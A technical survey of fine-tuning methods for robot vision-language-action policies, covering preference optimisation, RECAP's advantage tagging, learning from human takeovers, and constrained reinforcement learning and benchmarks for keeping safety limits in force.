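Most robot studies that use DPO pair a success with a failure. Like a reward that gives crushed and whole bags the same score, such pairs teach the robot to finish the task but give it little information about how to do it. For example, a policy might crush the bag in 60% of handovers, deliver it whole in 20% and drop it in 20%. If the pairs imply a reward of 1 for any delivery, crushed or whole, and 0 for a drop, and β is 0.5, the best policy crushes 73%, delivers 24% whole and drops 3%. The delivery rate rises from 80% to 97%, but the robot still crushes three bags for every one it delivers whole.

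To change that ratio, the developer needs pairs in which both bags arrive and only one is crushed. These pairs are harder to produce automatically, because a simulator or a success detector marks both runs as correct. They are also rare if the policy seldom uses the better grip. If a robot holds the edges 30% of the time and makes five attempts per task, it never uses that grip in 17% of tasks, and those tasks yield no such pair.

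### Unequal lengths and misplaced credit

Summing log-probabilities over a run distorts the loss when the runs differ in length, as careful and hurried runs usually do. Suppose a careful run of 200 steps is preferred to a hurried run of 100, and training raises the log-probability of every step in both by 0.05. The brackets become 10 and 5, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.47 although the policy has learned nothing about care. If the hurried run were the preferred one, the same change would raise the loss to 0.97. Dividing each sum by the number of steps removes this effect.

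However, averaging doesn't identify which actions led to the rejection. The loss lowers the probability of every action in the rejected run, including a good reach towards the bag. If only the ten steps around the grip mattered, just a twentieth of a 200-step run would be relevant to the preference.

*STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides runs into stages. For picking and placing, a program marks when the gripper reaches the object, lifts it and brings it near the goal, which splits the run into reach, grasp, transport and place. Training averages the log-probability changes within each stage and compares the two runs stage by stage, continuing to the next stage only if the previous one succeeded. Every stage gets equal weight, so a 10-step grasp counts as much as a 60-step transport.

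The method also subtracts a penalty for poor execution, such as the hand's average distance from the object while reaching, from each stage's score. According to Xu and colleagues, this focuses the update on the stages where the two runs differ most, but the published formula seems to do the opposite. If the rejected run has a large penalty at some stage, the gap between the two scores is wide before the policy has changed, so the loss is low and the update from that stage is weak. A penalty difference that adds 2 inside σ would cut the initial update to about a quarter of its strength without the penalty. The benefit may therefore come mostly from the division into stages.

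All tests took place in two simulators, SimplerEnv and ManiSkill3, with four tasks in each. The last two columns show results with added reinforcement learning in the simulator, where the robot practises and earns rewards for progress within each stage.

| Base model and simulator | Copying demonstrations | GRAPE's whole-run loss | Stage-by-stage preferences | Copying, then reinforcement learning | Copying, preferences, then reinforcement learning |
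|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 20.8% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 27.7% | 86.7% | 89.9% |

Preferences contributed little to the headline success rate of 98.0%, since reinforcement learning without them reached 94.6%, while preferences without reinforcement learning reached 51.6%. The stage-by-stage loss beat GRAPE's in every row, mostly through better grasping and placing. The whole-run loss made π0.5 perform worse than plain imitation did in both simulators. The preference pairs again compared successful runs with failed ones, so these results measure competence.

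Runs can also be divided more finely, so that every moment has its own comparison. In *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pairs come from a person who watches the robot, stops it when it goes wrong, rewinds it to just before the error and shows what it should have done. The failed and corrected movements therefore start from the same situation. For each later moment on the failed path, software constructs a preferred action chunk that curves back to the corrected path.

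On four real two-armed tasks, including inserting a USB plug and packing a pencil case, this method succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts. With both π0 and π0.5, it beat GRAPE's whole-run loss on every task, by 3 to 7 percentage points. That appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found whole-run preferences better than step-level ones and blamed noise in the individual steps. The results probably differ because the step-level preferences here came from human corrections, and a person's correction from the same situation is strong evidence about which action was better there.

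### Pairs without human judges

Asking people to rank runs is slow, so some researchers derive the pairs from existing demonstrations. In *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) do this to make VLAs rely more on the camera image, which they often underuse. When they added noise to the images, OpenVLA's predicted actions changed more in successful runs than in failed ones.

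Their method, VISTA, works on single action chunks instead of whole runs:

1. A tracking program follows 900 points through the next few frames of a demonstration, and VISTA draws the paths of 16 moving points on the current image.
2. The recorded chunk, which produced those paths, becomes the preferred answer. A chunk from an unrelated example in the same training batch becomes the rejected one.
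3. DPO, with a weight of 0.1, trains OpenVLA to prefer the chunk that matches the drawn paths.
4. At run time nobody can draw the future on the image, so a second model learns from ordinary images and instructions while also matching the internal activations of the first.

In LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, average success rose from 76.3% to 79.4%. In CALVIN, a simulated test that chains five tasks, the average number completed in a row rose from 3.31 to 3.34, and from 3.87 to 4.02 with a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. Chen and colleagues did not test a real robot. The rejected chunk is the right movement for another scene, so the training can improve hand-eye coordination but cannot teach the policy to prefer the gentler of two correct movements.

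Demonstrations can also be used to rank a model's own attempts. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) applied this idea to a traffic simulator at Waymo, the self-driving company. The model has one million parameters and generates eight seconds of movement for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It generated 64 continuations of each recorded scene, and a program used the frame-matching technique behind RAPL to rank them by how closely they resembled what people had done. The ranking took into account collisions, distance to the road's edge, clearance from others, control effort and speed, with collisions weighted most heavily. The 16 closest continuations became preferred examples, and the 16 furthest became rejected ones.

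A standard realism score rose from 0.721 to 0.739, compared with 0.761 for a model about 100 times larger. The five features also feed into the realism score, so the ranking and the test are not fully independent. The comparisons with simpler methods are still informative:

- Copying the best continuations without rejecting the worst gave 0.723. The rejected ones became more likely too, probably because both kinds came from the same model.
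- Treating the human recording as preferred and everything the model generated as rejected gave 0.720. The model already found the recordings very likely, and it learned to tell its own better continuations from its worse ones only 52% of the time, against 84% with the full method.
- Training on too few pairs made the model worse than before. Tian and Goel think it over-fitted to an incomplete signal.

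The choice of features also mattered. Ranking by collisions alone gave 0.724, while ranking by comfort alone gave 0.705 and led to more collisions. A developer who tunes a robot arm only for smoothness may run into the same problem. Tian's slides describe another version whose features came from 5,000 human rankings.

This method prefers the runs that most resemble the demonstrations, so it also reinforces the demonstrators' bad habits. In scenes where the operator squeezed the bag, the runs in which the robot squeezed it too would be closest to the recording and become the preferred ones. The method suits driving better, since human drivers mostly do what a passenger would want. It could also work for handling the bag, but only after someone had removed the squeezes from the reference recordings.

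### Policies without an exact probability

DPO needs the log-probability log π(a | o), which π0.5 and other flow-matching models do not supply. In principle, one can calculate it by following the model's whole path from random numbers to the finished movement, but *FlowCPO* (2026) describes this as requiring too much computation during training. The usual substitute is the model's training error. The developer mixes random noise into an action chunk, has the network predict the direction from the noise to the chunk, and measures the squared error. A smaller error suggests that the model is more likely to generate the chunk, so the negative of the error stands in for the log-probability. *DEFLECT* (2026), a preference method for robots with delayed control, treats this substitute only as a score, because the gap between it and the true log-probability can change as the network trains.

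*CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) tested the substitute on π0.5 in LIBERO, with about 200 pairs for each of four groups of tasks. It reports a gain of 1.15 points, from 96.85% to 98.0%, but the lower figure comes from the model developers' published results. When Liu ran the unmodified model, it also scored 98.0%, and it matched the trained model in each group (100%, 98%, 100% and 94%). The training did no measurable harm, but the experiment provides no evidence that it helped.

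The substitute also exposes a weakness in DPO itself, which constrains only the difference between the two runs. Suppose the unmodified model has an error of 0.50 on the edge grip and 0.40 on the squeeze, and training raises these to 0.60 and 1.20. The loss falls because the squeeze's error has risen by 0.70 more than the edge grip's, yet the policy is now worse at producing the edge grip. An error can grow without limit, so training can continue in this direction for a long time.

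Wu and colleagues saw this happen on a real robot. During plain DPO, the error on the preferred actions kept rising above its starting value while the gap between preferred and rejected stayed positive. They add two terms to the loss. The first, which can be called an anchor, penalizes the error on each action for moving away from the reference's error in either direction. The second trains the policy to copy the preferred actions. The table shows success on a cosmetics-packing task after one round of training, with objects in familiar positions and in areas the original training never covered.

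| Training | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying preferred actions only | 90% | 75% |
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and copying | 87% | 70% |
| DPO and anchor | 88% | 81% |
| DPO, anchor and copying | 94% | 91% |

Plain DPO made the policy almost unusable, and combining it with copying still worked worse than copying alone. Training on rejected actions helped only when the anchor limited how far the policy could move away from them, and mostly in unfamiliar positions. These results come from one task, but DPO on a flow-matching model will probably need something like the anchor.

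### What would show that a method learned manner

Among these methods, Tian's work with the bag, the cup and the fork is still the closest to a direct test of taste. It used DPO and had a user judge the results. Several changes to the usual experiment would strengthen the evidence.

One way to separate preference from task success is to build the pairs only from runs that completed the task, and to report how often the successful attempts were done in the preferred way. For example, when a robot hands over bags, a rise in the share of all attempts that deliver the bag undamaged may only mean that the robot drops fewer bags.

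A better control is to swap the labels. The developer trains two copies of the policy on identical pairs, marking the edge grip as preferred for one copy and the squeeze for the other. If one copy learns to hold the edges and the other to squeeze, the preferences caused the difference. If both deliver more bags but use the same grip, the training improved their competence. GRAPE's safety and efficiency versions are a partial form of this test, but a program ranked the runs and the evaluation used the same kind of measurement.

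The test objects should also be new, because a policy can memorise the grip for one brand of chips without learning to handle fragile packaging carefully. The judges should not know which version of the policy produced each run. A force sensor in the gripper could catch crushed bags that look whole.

Comparing policies takes more attempts than most studies make. Distinguishing a policy that delivers 60% of bags intact from one that delivers 80% takes at least 50 handovers with each. Tian's tests used 15 per task, which would often miss the difference.

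## Fine-tuning on human corrections and the outcomes of real runs

Demonstrations and preference pairs usually come from runs recorded before training began, so they contain little about the mistakes the trained policy will make. To collect that information, a developer can let the robot attempt the job while a person watches, takes over when something goes wrong and judges how each run ended. The developer then trains the policy on the results. The most fully documented case is RECAP, the method Physical Intelligence used to train its specialist models for espresso, boxes and laundry. π0.7 later matched the performance of those models.

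### Why a copying policy drifts

A robot trained to copy demonstrations still makes small errors, such as closing its gripper a centimetre off. Each error leaves it in a scene slightly unlike any demonstration, where its next action is likely to be worse. Physical Intelligence's own article about RECAP, *π\*0.6* (2025), gives these compounding errors as the reason it is easy to get a robot to succeed half the time and very hard to get it to succeed every time.

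Suppose a robot has a 1% chance each second of entering an unfamiliar situation and cannot recover from one. After a minute, 55% of runs would still be in familiar situations, and after 200 seconds, 13% would. If the robot had a 20% chance each second of recovering, it would be in familiar situations about 95% of the time, however long the task took.

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes, because skilled operators seldom make them. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a recovery in only 3.68% of the runs they sampled from the DROID dataset.

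Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a general remedy, DAgger, in 2011. The developer runs the policy, asks an expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. This is awkward with a real robot because few people can name the right motor command for a still image. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger (2019), a person watches the run and takes control when the robot gets into a bad state. The policy is then trained to copy what the person did. These corrections start from situations the policy got itself into, which the demonstrations lacked.

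### Backing out before trying again

People who take over from a robot tend to push the task forward from wherever it is stuck. In a simulated assembly task, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary corrections contained three to ten times as much pushing forward as backing out. Their method, RaC, requires operators to move the robot back to a familiar position, complete the current step, and then end the run. If they continued, later steps would start from situations that the policy wouldn't have reached alone. A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the grippers usually were in the demonstrations.

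Backing out of a failed attempt is easier to learn than the step itself, because a robot can start threading a hanger into a collar from many positions, but only a few movements get it in. Once the robot can back out, it can retry. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, the robot succeeds within three attempts about 94% of the time.

With five hours of data, a robot trained with RaC hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 attempts. Earlier, ALOHA Unleashed reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but in a different laboratory with a different setup. In their own laboratory, Hu and colleagues report that RaC needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations to do equally well, which is a safer estimate of the gain. They also don't count successful unaided runs toward the data total, although someone must be ready to step in during those runs too.

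RaC's successful runs were longer because the robot spent time retrying. In the same simulated task, one successful run by a policy trained only on demonstrations was also long, but because the arms kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in. Someone who wants to protect the parts would presumably prefer that the robot retry.

### RECAP step by step

Corrections have a ceiling, since a person has to notice the mistake and then do better than the robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, therefore combine them with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. They start from a VLA that they have already fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task, then repeat these steps:

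1. **Collect and label runs.** The robot attempts the task and a person marks each run as a success or a failure. In some runs an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. **Train a value function.** Each time step costs 1, a successful ending costs nothing more, and a failure costs a large fixed amount. The value of a moment is therefore minus the number of steps the robot still needs, and lower still if the run looks likely to fail. The value function is a smaller network than the policy, and sees the same images and instruction.
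3. **Compute the advantage** of each stretch of 50 steps, or one second, from the change in value.
4. **Tag each stretch.** The prompt gets the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage clears a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive. Corrections always count as positive.
5. **Retrain the policy** to copy all the data, good and bad, with the tags in the prompt. Training starts again from the pre-trained checkpoint in each round, because continuing from the previous round's model risks gradual drift.

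At run time the prompt contains the positive tag. The tags work like π0.7's quality scores, except that a model assigns them second by second.

Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps remain. The robot works for 50 steps, and the prediction is now 230. The 50 steps cost 50, so by the earlier formula the advantage is:

−50 + (−230) − (−300) = +20

The robot did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If it had fumbled during that second, leaving 290 steps to go, the advantage would be −50 − 290 + 300 = −40. In Physical Intelligence's example, the robot grips a portafilter, the handled basket that locks into an espresso machine, at the wrong angle. A good value function's estimate drops at the grasp, before the insertion fails.

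A rule of probability explains why asking for the positive tag changes what the robot does:

π(a | o, positive) = π(a | o) × P(positive | a, o) / P(positive | o)

The robot squeezes the chip bag in 70% of handovers and holds its edges in 30%. If 90% of edge grips and 10% of squeezes earn the positive tag, the tag appears on 34% of handovers, and 79% of those are edge grips. One round of training would raise the edge grip from 30% of handovers to about 79%. If the robot had never used the edge grip, the formula would leave it at zero. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores little and relies on chance variation and human corrections to introduce new behavior.

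### Throughput and the results

The main measure is throughput, the number of successful completions per hour:

throughput = 3,600 × success rate / average seconds per attempt

A robot that takes 300 seconds per box and succeeds 90% of the time completes 10.8 boxes an hour and spoils 1.2. One that takes 400 seconds and succeeds 98% of the time completes 8.8 and spoils about 0.2. The faster robot has higher throughput, but whether it is preferable depends on the cost of a spoiled box, which throughput doesn't measure.

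The table compares the finished models with the same VLA fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Runs collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 unaided runs | Throughput up about 50%, success above 90% after the first round |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, success still below 90% |
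| Double espresso | 200 seconds | One round of 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, success above 90% |
| Packaging boxes | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 unaided and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, success about 90% |

Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round and rose only after the second, so a developer who had stopped after 960 runs would have concluded that the method didn't work. The T-shirt result shows that corrections aren't always necessary. The robot was already folding at close to the operators' speed, so they had little room to improve on it.

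The paper and the company's article give different accounts of the espresso result. According to the paper, failures fell by about half. According to the article, on-robot experience more than doubled the success rate, which would mean that the robot started below 50% and that failures fell at least fivefold. The paper's figure is safer to use because the paper specifies the baseline model.

Amin and colleagues also tested two standard ways of training on advantages on the T-shirt task, using the data RECAP had collected. Advantage-weighted regression copies each action with a weight that grows with its advantage, so it largely ignores poor runs. The resulting policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly raises or lowers the probability of each action, within a limit on how far the policy may move. PPO needs action probabilities,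 which flow matching gives only approximately, and the researchers had to set a very tight limit to keep training stable. Both methods fell far short of RECAP's throughput.

The comparison covered one task, and both competing methods started from a model pre-trained without the advantage tags, so part of the gap may come from pre-training. PPO also normally collects fresh data every few updates, which is rarely practical on real robots. The test is therefore a fair guide to practice on real robots but weaker evidence about PPO in a simulator.

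### Removing one bad habit

RECAP's closest test to training on a preference used a single orange T-shirt, laid flat in a position from which the existing policy often folded it with the collar facing down. For this test, a fold counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

A shirt folded collar-down is still folded, so objecting to the collar's position is a judgement about how the job was done, not whether it was done. The researchers changed the definition of success without changing the training method, and the habit nearly disappeared. But the test used one shirt in one starting position, and the mistake was visible at the end of the run. Inspecting the finished pile would not reveal a habit such as swinging the arm too close to someone.

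The paper is also inconsistent about what produced this result. The main text says it came from reinforcement learning alone, without corrections or extra demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 unaided runs and another 658 with corrections for the same experiment. If the appendix is right, the test shows that RECAP as a whole can remove a habit, but not that outcome labels alone are enough.

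### Using the moment of takeover

A human takeover shows both what the person did and that they objected to what the robot was doing. HG-DAgger and RaC train only on the person's actions. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of information, marking the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and the person's actions as desirable.

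The method then trains on these labels much as DPO trains on pairs, but it scores each action separately. This suits robots because a person can't easily return to the exact same moment to record a matching good action. The loss rewards the policy for making desirable actions more likely, and undesirable ones less likely, than they were under the original policy. In both cases, it compares the change with how far the policy has drifted overall.

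Xia and colleagues tuned OpenVLA, which divides the range of each movement into numbered intervals and treats each number as a token. A neighbouring number produces nearly the same movement, but the token probabilities don't reflect that. Xia and colleagues therefore also measure the physical error between the policy's action and the example action. Desirable examples get more weight when the policy is far from them, and undesirable ones get more when it is still close.

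Across four simulated tasks, success rose from 40.5% to 48%, while DAgger-style copying of the same data gave 39%. On a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, 20 runs with corrections raised success from 65% to 85%, while copying them left it at 65%. Each real-arm figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gain is four extra successes. The pattern held when the researchers changed the stick's position, the tablecloth or the stick's colour, but success was only 30% to 55%.

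These results suggest that plain copying of corrections works poorly, yet Hu and colleagues found that HG-DAgger beat an equal amount of new demonstrations. One likely reason is that they had more corrections, collected over many rounds (up to ten on one task), whereas Xia and colleagues collected 50 runs per simulated task and 20 on the real arm. Mixing a small batch of corrections into hundreds of clean demonstrations may just make the policy less precise.

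The ten-step window is crude because it covers only half a second at the 20 steps a second used in the real arm's demonstrations. If an operator takes a full second to react, the window marks the wrong actions, and it misses a bad grasp made several seconds earlier. RECAP's value function can in principle identify earlier mistakes, but only those that change the predicted outcome.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, turn human corrections into written commands. When an operator nudges the arm with a controller, software adds up the movement over five steps. If the arm has moved more than a millimetre along some axis, it writes a command such as "move right and forward". A small second network learns to apply such commands by shifting the random numbers from which the main policy generates the arm's movement.

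After 101 minutes of practice, the robot reached 100% success on three bolt-handling tasks, with 25 trials each. HG-DAgger averaged about 25%, and the same system without the second network reached 86.7% after 128 minutes. The operator could give commands during testing, and the paper doesn't separate runs with help from runs without it, so the 100% may describe a robot and a person working together. In five of ten attempts, the robot stood up, picked up and assembled four bolts in a row. The commands also record the direction of a nudge but not the reason for it. If someone moves the arm left to avoid a glass, the robot learns to move left, which is wrong when the glass is on the left.

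### Practising only the hardest seconds

RECAP retrains billions of parameters after each batch of runs, which is too slow for learning a delicate movement in an afternoon. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, freeze the VLA and train two very small networks beside it. First they compress the VLA's internal activations into one short list of numbers, the RL token, by training it to hold enough information to rebuild the originals. One small network, the critic, uses the token to predict how likely an action is to lead to success. The other, the actor, takes the VLA's proposed movement and adjusts it. The actor minimises

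−Q(x, a) + β × ‖a − ã‖²

where x is the token and the robot's joint readings, a is the actor's movement, ã is the VLA's proposal and Q is the critic's prediction. The second term keeps the robot near what the VLA would have done, and removing it caused the largest drop in performance of any change the researchers tried.

The small networks control only the critical phase, the 5 to 20 seconds in which a screwdriver meets a screw or a plug meets its socket. During training, an operator decides when that phase begins, can take over from the robot, and signals success or failure at the end. Training on 15 minutes to five hours of robot data made the critical phase up to three times faster across four tasks. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%.

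On the Ethernet plug task, fine-tuning the VLA on the same corrections matched RL Token's success rate but not its speed, because a policy that imitates people is limited by their pace. Half of RL Token's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot also learned a technique that nobody had shown it. When the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggling until the plug slid in.

The wiggle is good evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond imitation. But it is also a new way of handling someone's equipment that no person chose, and an operator who only marks whether the plug went in cannot object to it. Nobody reported whether the wiggling wore out the socket.

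### What the training counts as better

The methods differ most in how they treat the moments around a takeover.

| Method | The robot's actions before the takeover | The person's correction |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Left out | Copied |
| RaC (Hu and colleagues) | Left out | Copied, as a move back and then a move forward |
| Action preference optimisation (Xia and colleagues) | Last ten steps marked undesirable | Marked desirable |
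| RECAP (Amin and colleagues) | Tagged by the value function | Always tagged positive |
| Talk-and-tweak (Jin and colleagues) | Kept, to learn which actions lead to success | Copied and paired with a worded command |
| RL Token (Xu and colleagues) | Kept, to learn which actions lead to success | Replaces the VLA's proposal in the training data |

Suppose an operator takes over because the arm is swinging close to a wine glass, before anything has gone wrong, and the run ends well. Xia and colleagues' method would count the swing as undesirable. RECAP might still tag it positive, because the swing was quick and nothing about it would lead the value function to predict failure. Takeovers could therefore be a good source of judgements about how a robot does a task, if operators were told to step in when they disliked how it was doing it. In these studies they mostly stepped in to prevent failures.

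RECAP's objective contains only the success label and the number of steps. The label can cover more than completion: raters judged each run on several qualities, which the researchers merged into one verdict. The strictness of that verdict matters a great deal. Suppose squeezing the chip bag takes 150 steps and leaves it whole 20% of the time, while the edge grip takes 200 steps and leaves it whole 90% of the time. Suppose also that a failure adds a penalty of 1,000 steps and that the starting point is the usual 70/30 mixture.

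| Grip | Advantage if any delivery counts | Advantage if the bag must arrive whole |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze | +15 | −195 |
| Edge grip | −35 | +455 |

Training with the loose label would teach the robot to crush more bags and crush them faster. Switching to the strict label, with no other change to the method, would teach it the edge grip instead.

Among runs that pass, faster ones get higher advantages. Say the robot normally waits a second before letting go of the bag, to be sure the person has hold of it. The value function's estimate already includes the wait, so waiting has an advantage of about zero. A run that skips it finishes 50 steps sooner and has an advantage of about +50. Over several rounds the wait would disappear, unless the bag fell often enough or raters failed the runs that left it out. The same pressure applies to other precautions that rarely change the result, such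 as slowing down near a child. Raters could fail runs for rudeness or roughness as well as for mistakes. Another option is to tag runs on several named qualities, as Torne and colleagues do, though none of these studies combines that with a RECAP-style value function on real robots.

RECAP also labels corrections as positive without checking them. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that taking over mid-run is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. An operator who takes over may hesitate for a second and jerk the arm before starting the correction. The value function might score that second at −40, but the policy is still trained on it as an example of good work. RaC's routine of backing out first probably helps, since the operator then starts the real correction from a familiar position. Developers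 could also score corrections with the value function, as they do other data, but this might reject good corrections from situations that are rare in its training data.

### The labour behind a round of practice

Two rounds on the boxes took 1,920 runs. If every run had lasted the full 600 seconds, that would be 320 robot-hours, or more than 100 for each of the three robots, though most runs were presumably shorter. People had to label the outcome of each run, correct the robot during 720 of them, and reset the scene between runs. Amin and colleagues list these three tasks as the parts of their system that still depend on human effort.

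Resets take up a large share of data collection time. RL Token outperformed the base policy on the Ethernet plug after five minutes of data from the critical phase, but collecting that data took about 40 minutes in all. The researchers suggest that reward models could do the labelling, though mistakes like the wrong-drawer scores would then affect what the robot practises.

Another way to save labour is to predict the results of most attempts instead of running them. In *WISE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the policy propose several movements at moments when the robot is about to touch something. A video model predicts what the cameras would show after each movement, a reward model scores the predicted frames for progress and completion, and training favours the movements that score best. The method predicts the result of each movement twice and discards comparisons where the two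 predictions disagree too much. Across five simulated tasks, average success rose from 49.7% to 59.5% for π0, compared with 53.8% using DPO, and from 52.3% to 60.2% for π0.5.

Imagined runs don't break cups or need resetting, but they can't show damage that cameras would miss, such as broken chips in a sealed bag.

A robot can also offset part of the cost of practice by doing useful work at the same time. Physical Intelligence collected its box-folding data in a factory that used the boxes to package chocolates. This gives the developer realistic runs and a customer who will notice badly folded boxes, but the customer has to deal with the failures.

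## Keeping safety limits in force during fine-tuning and use

Over several rounds of practice, RECAP would tend to remove the pause before the robot lets go of a bag. A customer might accept that, but training should never weaken a limit on how hard the gripper may close on a hand. A limit that is just another term in the reward has no special protection against this.

As with the earlier penalty for pinched fingers, the reward for extra speed can outweigh the expected penalty for harm. If each collision carries a penalty of 10, a quicker swing that earns an extra 0.5 offsets the penalty for one more collision in every 20 runs. If a later round of fine-tuning doubles the reward for speed but leaves the penalty at 10, the same swing offsets one more collision in every 10 runs. The limit is then half as strict, although nobody decided to relax it.

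### Training under a constraint

The alternative is to leave collisions out of the reward and cap them separately:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

J_r is the policy's average total reward per run, J_c is its average total safety cost, and b is the budget. Training still needs a price for safety violations, called the multiplier λ, but it adjusts that price as it goes. The policy maximises J_r − λ × J_c, and after each batch of runs

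λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − b))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a fast handover earns 0.5 more than a slow one and collides 5% of the time, the slow one never collides, and the budget is 2%. At λ = 8 the fast handover still pays, because the expected penalty is only 0.4. The measured cost is 0.03 over budget, so with η at 50 the multiplier rises to 9.5 and then to 11. The penalty is now 0.55, the policy switches to slow handovers, and λ drifts back down until speed pays again.

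The best policy under this constraint uses the fast handover 40% of the time, which produces a collision rate of exactly 2%. The constraint caps the average collision rate, so maximising reward pushes the policy up to that cap.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, brought this approach to VLAs. They trained a simulated mobile robot to find and pick up objects in 150,000 generated indoor scenes and planted hazards such as tight corners, fragile collections, knives balanced on table edges and live stovetops. Getting stuck in a corner or touching dangerous equipment adds 1 to the cost for each time step it lasts, while each of the other violations, such as damaging something fragile nearby, adds 1 in total. The researchers set the budget at 20% of the final cost of a policy trained only for the task.

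| Task | Task reward only | Reward minus safety costs | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% success, cost 12.4 | 75.0% success, cost 4.8 | 86.5% success, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% success, cost 7.1 | 91.8% success, cost 7.5 | 92.8% success, cost 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5% success, cost 43.4 | 45.0% success, cost 18.2 | 63.7% success, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, total cost fell by 84% and success rose slightly. The planted hazards mattered a great deal, since the cost of finding an object was 5.0 when the researchers trained in plain one-room scenes instead. They also deployed a policy on a real two-armed robot, but report only that the demonstration was successful.

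The budget for finding an object was about 2.3, a large improvement on 12 but still much looser than one would want around a child's hand. The limit also held less well outside training conditions, with the cost of the combined task rising from about 9 to 15.3 when the researchers changed the colours in the simulator.

Average cost doesn't show how many runs broke a limit. A successor, *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), counted a run as successful only if it had no violations, and by that measure SafeVLA scored 59% on navigation and 34% on fetching. The average costs in the two papers nearly match, so if the tests are comparable, close to half of the fetches SafeVLA completed involved at least one violation.

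ShieldVLA replaces the running price with a question about each moment: can the robot still avoid a violation from here? It uses a quantity from control theory called the reachability value,

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over future times of ℓ(s_t)

where ℓ is the safety margin, positive when things are safe and negative during a violation. Consider an arm 10 cm from someone's hand, moving towards it at 1 metre a second. If its hardest braking is 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 cm to stop. The margin now is +10 cm, but V is −10 cm, because the collision is already unavoidable if the hand stays put.

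A network called a safety critic learns to estimate this value. Training uses only the task reward when the critic rates a situation as safe, and only the push back towards safety otherwise. The margins come from a vision-language model that grades camera frames on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Software then calibrates these grades against a yes-or-no record of whether anything unsafe happened in the run.

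Violation-free success rose to 68% on navigation and 49% on fetching. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic as an ordinary penalty on another navigation task, success was 33% instead of 54%, so the separation seems to help. They report that safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, although their five per-environment figures average to about 47%. All the tests were in simulation, and even the best of these policies failed or broke a limit in about a third of runs.

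### Limits that depend on meaning

Many household safety limits depend on what the objects are, which makes them harder to define than a collision. Roboticists call this semantic safety. The standard example is the instruction "Place paper under this", which is harmless if "this" is a plant pot but could start a fire if it is a hot pan, and a force sensor would not detect the difference.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark for safety judgements built from real scenes and hospital injury reports. It also tests robot constitutions, written rules that a language model consults before it approves an action. Software drafted the rules from the data, then amended them to cover cases where a general rule gave a bad answer. The best generated constitution agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often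 than human-written constitutions or no constitution, but it still disagreed in about one case in six. Sermanet and colleagues argue for rules that people can read and edit, and against a single universal constitution, which seems right because hospital wards and garages differ so much.

The second version of the benchmark added limits specific to the robot's body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gave models an image and a rule, for example that each arm can carry 10 kg, objects of 10 to 20 kg need both arms, and nothing heavier may be lifted. The models had to point to the objects they could safely lift. The models of September 2025 broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The three largest recognised the type of danger in written scenarios more than 90% of the time, so they were much better at identifying injury risks than at judging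 what a particular gripper can hold. Training on worked examples of reasoning about such constraints produced models that outperformed all the others tested.

Newer models do better. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a supervising model refuses unsafe tool calls from a VLA and asks for human help when unsure. These benchmarks test the model that reasons about the task, but a VLA can move the arm without that reasoning.

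### Whether a backbone's caution reaches the arm

A vision-language-action (VLA) model starts from a vision-language model that has learned a lot about things that matter for safety, such as knives, babies and power sockets. Robot fine-tuning can damage that knowledge. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu et al., 2025) reports that learning to produce actions often weakens the original model's reasoning and understanding. Its method reduces the damage by writing robot movements as ordinary language, so that training needs to change the model very little.

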